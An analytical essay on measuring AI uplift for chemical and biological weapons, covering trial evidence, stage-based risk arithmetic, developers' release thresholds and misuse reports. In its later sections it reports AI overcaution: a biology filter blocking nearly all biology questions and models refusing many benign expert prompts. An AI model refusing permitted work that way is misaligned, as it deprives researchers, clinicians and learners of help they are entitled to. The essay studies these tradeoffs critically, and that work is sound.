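The schedules cannot list every dangerous chemical. According to the National Academies, chemists have made or isolated more than 200 million chemicals and identify another every three or four seconds. This is partly why the Convention's ban depends on a chemical's purpose as well as on the lists. Inspections also focus on states and industry, so national law, suppliers and police have to deal with individuals.

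Governments share reports of theft, loss, smuggling and other unauthorised activity involving radioactive material through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety and security. Its *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* has collected these reports since 1995, along with reports of scams in which sellers pass off harmless material as radioactive. The reports help governments spot patterns and weaknesses, but the protection comes from the people who guard the material and the authorities who look for it when it goes missing.

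The database held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 (nearly 8%) were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, 68% probably were not, and the intent in the remaining 24% was unclear. Even if the other classifications are right, the share connected with trafficking or malicious use could therefore be between about 8% and 32%.

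The yearly figures are even more uncertain. The IAEA (2025) classified three of the 147 incidents reported in 2024 as probably related to trafficking or malicious use, and lacked the information to judge another 21. The total rose to 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributed the increase to late reports of earlier incidents, according to the industry news agency NucNet. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything that year. Reporting is voluntary, so a state that reported nothing may have had no incidents, missed them or chosen not to report them.

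These totals show that custody sometimes fails, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how much material was in use and how many losses went unreported. They also can't tell from the totals how many people custody deterred or stopped, since someone who never got near a source would usually leave no record.

AI advice could still weaken material controls indirectly. Amazon's chemistry participants made some gains in the non-scientific parts of their plans, and the OPCW group warned that monitoring purchases may give only a partial picture when laboratories take orders remotely. However, a model cannot by itself grant legal access to a controlled chemical or remove a guard from a storage site.

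Controls can also change for political reasons. The United States ended a programme to dispose of surplus plutonium in May 2025 and made the material available to industry. Russia formally withdrew from a plutonium disposal agreement with the United States that October. An assessment that assumes material controls are fixed could become outdated even if AI stopped improving.

### From the biology trial to chemistry

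At most, we could use Hong and colleagues' trial to estimate how much a model would help novices with chemistry if someone else had supplied the materials and equipment.

The finding that carries over best between weapon classes is that a model's knowledge does not automatically become finished work. Steinöcker's laboratory tests of computer-generated routes and Anthropic's small chemistry trial offer some evidence that this holds in chemistry as well as biology, although neither study measured whether AI helps people in a chemistry laboratory.

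An unworkable plan can look like a lack of skill, and this lesson from Rodriguez and colleagues probably applies to chemistry too. A chemistry trial should therefore record what each person was trying to do and whether they finished.

The completion rates do not carry over. They differed widely even between two biology trials, one by Hong and colleagues and the other reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*.

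The estimated effect of AI is also hard to transfer to chemistry. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. If 40% of novices could complete a chemistry task without AI, that multiplier would raise the rate to 57%, but if 80% could, it would give an impossible 114%. The multiplier therefore has to shrink as tasks get easier, and nobody knows how hard a comparable chemistry task would be for novices.

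Danzig's contrast between chemistry and biology doesn't settle whether AI uplift would be larger or smaller in chemistry, because useful written instructions also help people who have only the internet. An AI model might then help mainly when the instructions fail, which is when its advice is hardest to check.

Expert intuition is a weak substitute for a trial. Hong and colleagues' results on two biology tasks, though imprecise, were nearly the opposite of what they had expected, so we shouldn't put much trust in predictions about a different science.

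The missing evidence is a trial in which novices attempt harmless proxy tasks in biology and chemistry, with and without a model. This would show directly whether uplift in one predicts uplift in the other. The trial would need to be large because, by a standard calculation, detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size, though fewer if everyone attempts both tasks.

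Such a trial would also face practical problems that McCaslin and colleagues list for uplift studies in general. People in the comparison group may use AI tools after hours, and people who share a laboratory may affect one another's results. Separate rooms would reduce copying but add to the cost.

### From ordinary and illicit chemistry to chemical weapons

Making a chemical weapon may be much harder than making the harmless compounds that students produce every day in teaching laboratories or the illegal drugs that criminals produce in hidden ones. Brent and McKelvey generalize across an even wider gap, from the chemistry behind Breivik's bomb to work with viruses.

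These examples do show that people without advanced degrees can carry out some chemistry. Illegal drug production also shows that secrecy and legal controls do not stop everyone.

But the cases show much less about how likely an attempt is to succeed. Students have teachers, tested instructions and legal supplies. Drug producers may learn from others in the trade and can make the same product many times. Their sales pay for failures, and customers' complaints reveal some of them. Someone secretly making a chemical weapon would usually have fewer people to learn from and fewer chances to practise.

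Illicit drug producers have to avoid the police, but people making chemical weapons agents face stricter treaty controls and may be handling a far more dangerous product. Producing the chemical is also only one stage of making a weapon. Success in ordinary or illicit chemistry is therefore mainly evidence about basic chemical technique, and we can infer little from it about the later stages.

Aum Shinrikyo is a closer comparison because its chemists did make a weapons agent. Their chemical training and the cult's money were not enough to make the project quick or easy. Bad management caused some of the trouble, though, so the case isn't a reliable measure of how hard the chemistry alone is.

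To judge how well findings carry over, we would need to know how many people attempt illicit chemistry and give up, how long the successful ones take, and how many had a teacher. Police and court records could help, and researchers could publish totals from them without describing any methods. The records would miss people who were never caught, including the most capable producers and those who gave up. Measuring uplift would also require records of people with and without AI.

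### From novices to trained scientists

The same conditions apply when carrying findings over from one group of users to another. Studies define "novice" differently, so McCaslin and colleagues ask researchers to state their definition and the smallest effect their study could detect.

Compared with a novice, a trained chemist has different skills, may lack a controlled material rather than basic advice, and can often recognise bad advice before spending a week on it.

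Novices start with less, so they can gain more from a model than trained scientists do on a single step, but they can still gain less over a whole project. Suppose a project has ten steps and a model gives the right advice on 70% of them. A novice can solve none of the steps alone and cannot spot the model's errors. A trained scientist can solve 60% alone and can always recognise when the model is right. If the scientist's mistakes are independent of the model's, the scientist will get 88% of the steps right with the model's help.

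| User | One step, without and with the model | All ten steps, without and with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% and 70% | 0% and about 3% |
| Trained scientist | 60% and 88% | about 0.6% and about 28% |

The scientist gains far more on the whole project, even though the novice gains far more on each step. The example probably overstates scientists' ability, since real scientists do not always recognise the right answer and may share a model's blind spots. It also leaves out manual skill, but it shows why a small gain for novices does not rule out a large one for trained people.

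The warning that models make mistakes applies to scientists as well as novices, but the size of the uplift found for novices does not carry over to scientists. We still lack a trial that gives both groups the same harmless project and measures how many errors each group catches and how many people finish.

### From small-scale work to larger production

The OPCW group counts the experience needed to scale up a process as part of the tacit knowledge that has held back illicit synthesis. Larger production depends more than small-scale work on equipment, organisation and avoiding detection, and it uses engineering skills that a person may not learn at the bench. Each failed run costs more and may be more dangerous, so people get fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

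Failure in a small-scale trial is stronger evidence about larger production than success is. If people cannot make a small amount of something even with a model's help, they are unlikely to manage a larger amount under similar conditions. If they succeed, they have overcome one barrier, but later ones may still stop them. A high success rate in a laboratory trial would therefore be a reason for concern about the early work, but would leave the chance of larger production uncertain.

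Planning studies can cover both small-scale work and larger production without scoring them separately. Gupta and colleagues defined production to include both the initial work and scaling up, and graded it as a single stage. A plan that was good on small-scale work but poor on larger production could therefore score the same as one that was mediocre on both.

Separate scores would help, but graders would still be judging work that nobody had done. Companies that use AI to develop harmless products could provide better evidence by recording how often a process that worked in the laboratory also worked in production, and how much the model helped at each stage. Their staff are trained and work openly, so their results would still need careful adjustment before being applied to someone working alone in secret.

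## From study results to risk estimates and release decisions

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, before anyone knows how likely it is to contribute to an attack. Each kind of study addresses part of that question. Combining their results into a risk estimate takes simple arithmetic and many assumptions.

### Multiplying the stages

The simplest approach is to treat a weapons project as a series of stages and multiply the chances of passing each one. The expected number of successful attacks is that overall chance times the number of attempts. In an invented example, if the chances of passing four stages are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success, and a hundred attempts would produce 0.1 successes on average.

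| Change | Chances at the four stages | Overall chance | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| First stage becomes certain | 1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Second stage becomes certain | 0.5, 1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Every stage improves 1.42-fold | 0.71, 0.142, 0.284, 0.142 | 0.0041 | 4.1 |
| Five tries at the last stage | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.41 | 0.0041 | 4.1 |

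Guaranteeing success at the first stage would only double the overall chance of success, because half the people already pass it. But if AI multiplied the success rate at every stage by 1.42, Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for laboratory tasks, the overall chance would roughly quadruple, even though a test of any single stage would show only a modest effect.

The uncertainty also multiplies across the stages. The range around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62. If the true figure were at the bottom of the range for every stage, the overall chance would fall to 0.0003. If it were at the top, the overall chance would rise to about 0.036, even with the first stage capped at a probability of 1. The higher chance is about 120 times the lower, and both are compatible with the best laboratory trial available. That trial covered only laboratory work, so applying its estimate to obtaining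 materials or avoiding detection is a guess.

Multiplying the success rates for each stage is correct only if each rate applies to people who have passed all the earlier stages. Stages are rarely independent, because someone who can pass one is more likely to pass the next. In Hong and colleagues' internet group, 18% of people succeeded at DNA assembly and 12% at virus production. If these results were independent, about 2% would have succeeded at both. Instead, 6.6% succeeded at both and at cell culture. That is only five people, but it suggests that multiplying results from separate tests could seriously underestimate what the most capable people can do.

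People also retry. Someone with a 10% chance of passing the last stage has a 41% chance of passing it at least once in five independent tries, which raises the overall chance as much as the 1.42-fold gain at every stage. But real retries are not independent, and they may add nothing if the person never works out what went wrong and keeps failing for the same reason.

AI may also change who tries. Suppose 100 people would have tried without AI, each with a 0.001 chance of success, and readily available advice attracts 300 less capable people, each with a 0.0002 chance. The average chance of success falls from 0.001 to 0.0004, but the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.1 to 0.16. The risk could therefore grow even as the success rate falls. But some of the newcomers might otherwise have used a gun or a bomb, with a much better chance of killing someone.

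### Small chances and severe outcomes

A barrier that AI does not affect, such as control of materials, lowers the absolute risk but not necessarily the relative uplift. If the example had a fifth stage with a 1% chance of success, the 1.42-fold gain at each of the first four would raise the overall chance from one in 100,000 to about four in 100,000. It would then be accurate to say both that the risk had quadrupled and that success remained extremely unlikely.

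How much a small probability of success matters depends on how many people an attack would kill. With the original four stages and 20 attempts in a decade, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.02 to 0.08, and the most likely outcome would still be that none succeeds. If each successful attack killed 100 people, expected deaths would rise from two to eight. If each killed a million, they would rise from 20,000 to 80,000.

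The larger figure is easy to misuse. An attack that kills a million people would presumably be much harder to carry out than one that kills a hundred, so its probability of success should be lower. An analyst who multiplies a guessed probability by a guessed death toll can reach almost any conclusion. Still, the calculation shows why people who agree that an attack is unlikely can disagree about whether to accept the risk, since they may have different views of how bad the worst case could be.

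### How three developers word their thresholds

Developers base release decisions on capability thresholds, and rarely on an explicit calculation of this kind. Anthropic (2026) has committed to publishing reports that quantify the risk from its models, but its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are qualitative.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns helping people with basic technical backgrounds, and its higher CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary on a personal website, describes CB-1 as helping people with such backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, so it covers every stage from getting the weapon to using it.

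The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar pair of levels. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully helps novices with a basic relevant background create known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do with the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could, when connected to equipment, complete the whole process of creating a regulated or new biological threat without a human.

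The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for all four weapon classes. A model reaches that level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

Reflection compares Beam with other open-weight models, so a long series of small improvements might never count as material. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, against which small improvements add up. But many models may exceed OpenAI's threshold by late 2026, and the comparison would then give OpenAI little help in deciding whether releasing one more would increase the risk.

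Google DeepMind's wording is closest to a calculation of expected harm, which depends on how many people try, how much damage they do, and how much the model helps. It is also the hardest to test, because an uplift study can estimate how much the model helps, but someone has to guess the other two. Anthropic and OpenAI describe abilities that a study can measure more directly, but crossing one of their thresholds doesn't show how likely an attack is.

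The wording can also change, as it did when Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a site that tracks companies' policies, the old text covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new text requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes this as a clarification.

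The change looks like more than that. A model could save such a team months of work without being able to replace a world-leading specialist, so it might have met the old wording but not the new one. The new wording is more specific, and graders can at least compare a model's work with a specialist's. But it took effect two weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, and outsiders would find it easier to trust later decisions if Anthropic also assessed its models against the old wording.

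### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, mainly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 in testing and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human expertise. The company released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already put on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

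The comparison saves a lot of work, but the resulting decision can be no more certain than the earlier one it relies on. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post on that model's system card, Anthropic was not especially confident about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that the model still made too many hard-to-catch mistakes, and used strong safeguards partly because that conclusion might be wrong.

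Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's description of an exercise in which scientists had 16 hours to work with the model on one of two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in time without the model.

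If the graders were right, Mythos 5.2 cut three weeks of work to two days. But no report from these exercises, with this model or earlier ones, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

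So the model saved a lot of time on proposals that the graders did not find very feasible. The time savings are also uncertain, because nobody did the same work without the model. The feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision better, though they too are only graders' opinions.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2. He objects that Anthropic has not clearly said what result would have changed its mind. He also expects a step change at some point, when a new model or a clever user overcomes the remaining weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

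His worry fits the stage arithmetic, since the chance of success could jump once a model overcomes the one weakness holding a project back. Comparing each model with the previous one is a poor way to predict such a jump. Tracking the disqualifying weaknesses separately would be better, and Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5.5 suggests that the company does some of this. However, users may find ways around the weaknesses months after release, which no test before release can detect. To detect them, Anthropic would have to repeat the exercise on models already in use, with people who have had time to learn to use them well.

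Anthropic also applies a different burden of proof to each threshold. In 2025 it applied stricter protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic training. It called this a "precautionary decision". Doubt was enough to trigger safeguards at the lower threshold, but at the higher one, CB-2, Anthropic has concluded that its models fall short despite some doubt. There may be good reasons for the difference, since few teams could attempt a novel weapon and stronger restrictions would affect more researchers. The expanded safeguards also reduce the practical consequences of being wrong. But a finding that a model "has not reached CB-2" is less reassuring than it sounds, because it does not mean that Anthropic has ruled CB-2 out.

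### Suspicious use by working scientists

Thresholds concern what people could do with a model, but developers can also look at what people actually do with it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which the company's models had helped with research that could support biological weapons, or had blocked requests for such help. Anthropic banned the accounts. It believes no company had previously published this kind of evidence about its own platform.

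The cases show little about the users' intent. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. Research of this kind can also lead to vaccines and medicines. Some users concealed who they were or what they were doing, which justifies a closer look. But they were using the models from places where Anthropic does not offer them, so they had a reason to hide even if their research was innocent.

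Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests tend to come from unsophisticated people, while a capable actor would make the work look beneficial. It adds that scientists may not know the purpose of their own research, as many in the Soviet programme did not. Both points are reasonable, but together they make suspicion very hard to disprove, because harmless-looking research is also what a sophisticated weapons programme would produce. Evidence from outside the conversations, such as who funds the work and what happens to the results, would be far more informative.

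Press coverage went further than the evidence. Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, described the cases as "potential plots", though it also reported that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate.

The five cases show that some trained scientists with institutional support want these models enough to break the rules to get them. These scientists are very different from the novices in most uplift trials. Novices may also be seeking this kind of help, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, and a crude request that a filter stopped would not have qualified. The cases also don't show how common such research is. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though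 some had notable potential for misuse.

There is even less evidence on uplift. Anthropic estimated that its model's contribution in one case was limited and mainly clerical, and it says that across the cases the help ranged from organising documents to real acceleration of research. The scientists already had training and colleagues, and nobody knows what they would have achieved with another model or none. None of the biological cases involved the Fable or Mythos models, so they also provide little evidence of what Anthropic's strongest models would have added.

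Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers seek out its models for work with potential military uses, and does not present them as evidence of an imminent threat that Claude has made worse. This reading is fair, and it matters for the risk estimate mainly because it suggests who might be making attempts. It does not provide an estimate of how many of those attempts are aimed at a weapon or how much AI improves their chances.

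### Blocking before uplift is proved

One reason to act before a laboratory trial shows clear uplift is that people could have been using the model for months by then. Another is that a developer can loosen a filter that turns out to be too strict, but cannot undo an attack.

Anthropic followed this reasoning when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected the filter to block many harmless requests. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while Anthropic improved the filter. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users still got an answer.

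Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards on all topics combined were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This average does not show the effect on biologists, who could barely use the model for their work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

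In August, Anthropic retrained the filter, which then sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model in testing. The change mostly helped clinicians, people studying biology and people asking about their health. The filter still blocked requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

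Outside measurements also show that models refuse a substantial share of benign questions. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses 542 prompts written by specialists to test what models refuse and what they answer. Between early October and early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57%, while most models' scores barely changed. Some of the benign prompts are deliberately borderline, so an ordinary user would probably meet fewer refusals than these figures suggest. But even after the improvement, the model failed to answer a large share of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask.

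False positives are hard to avoid because dangerous users are so rare. Suppose one in 100,000 people asking advanced biology questions intends harm, and a filter stops that person along with 5% of everyone else. It would block about 5,000 legitimate users for each dangerous one. If each loses an hour, the total is roughly two and a half years of one person's work. Suppose also that the model would have raised the dangerous person's chance of a successful attack from 0.001 to 0.004, and that an attack would kill 1,000 people. Stopping that person saves three lives on average, which most people would think worth the lost time.

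Both the benefit and the harm of a block depend heavily on how much better the blocked model is than the next best one. If the dangerous person could get nearly the same help from another model, the filter would save far fewer than three lives, but the blocked scientists would also lose less because they could use that model too. Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". If so, blocking has a large benefit, but it also deprives legitimate researchers of something they can't replace. Anthropic's September account of misuse was more cautious and described the evidence about current models as uncertain.

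An hour per person may also greatly underestimate the harm a block does. If a block delayed an important treatment by even a few weeks, people could die who would otherwise have lived, and nobody could identify them. When developers restrict a model because they can't rule out uplift, the restriction can last indefinitely, because small, noisy studies can almost never rule it out. These developers should say what evidence would persuade them to relax the restriction, and pay for studies large enough to provide it.

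Giving different people different access reduces the conflict. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos. SecureBio's test similarly divides biology into a narrow set of topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict, riskier research topics for verified scientists, and the rest, which is open to all.

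Verification should work well against novices, who have no laboratory or employer to vouch for them, but less well against trained people. The scientists in Anthropic's September cases were affiliated with real institutions, and the government researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would presumably have passed a credential check. Developers that give scientists fuller access will still need to monitor how it is used, and some researchers will object to a company reading their unpublished work.
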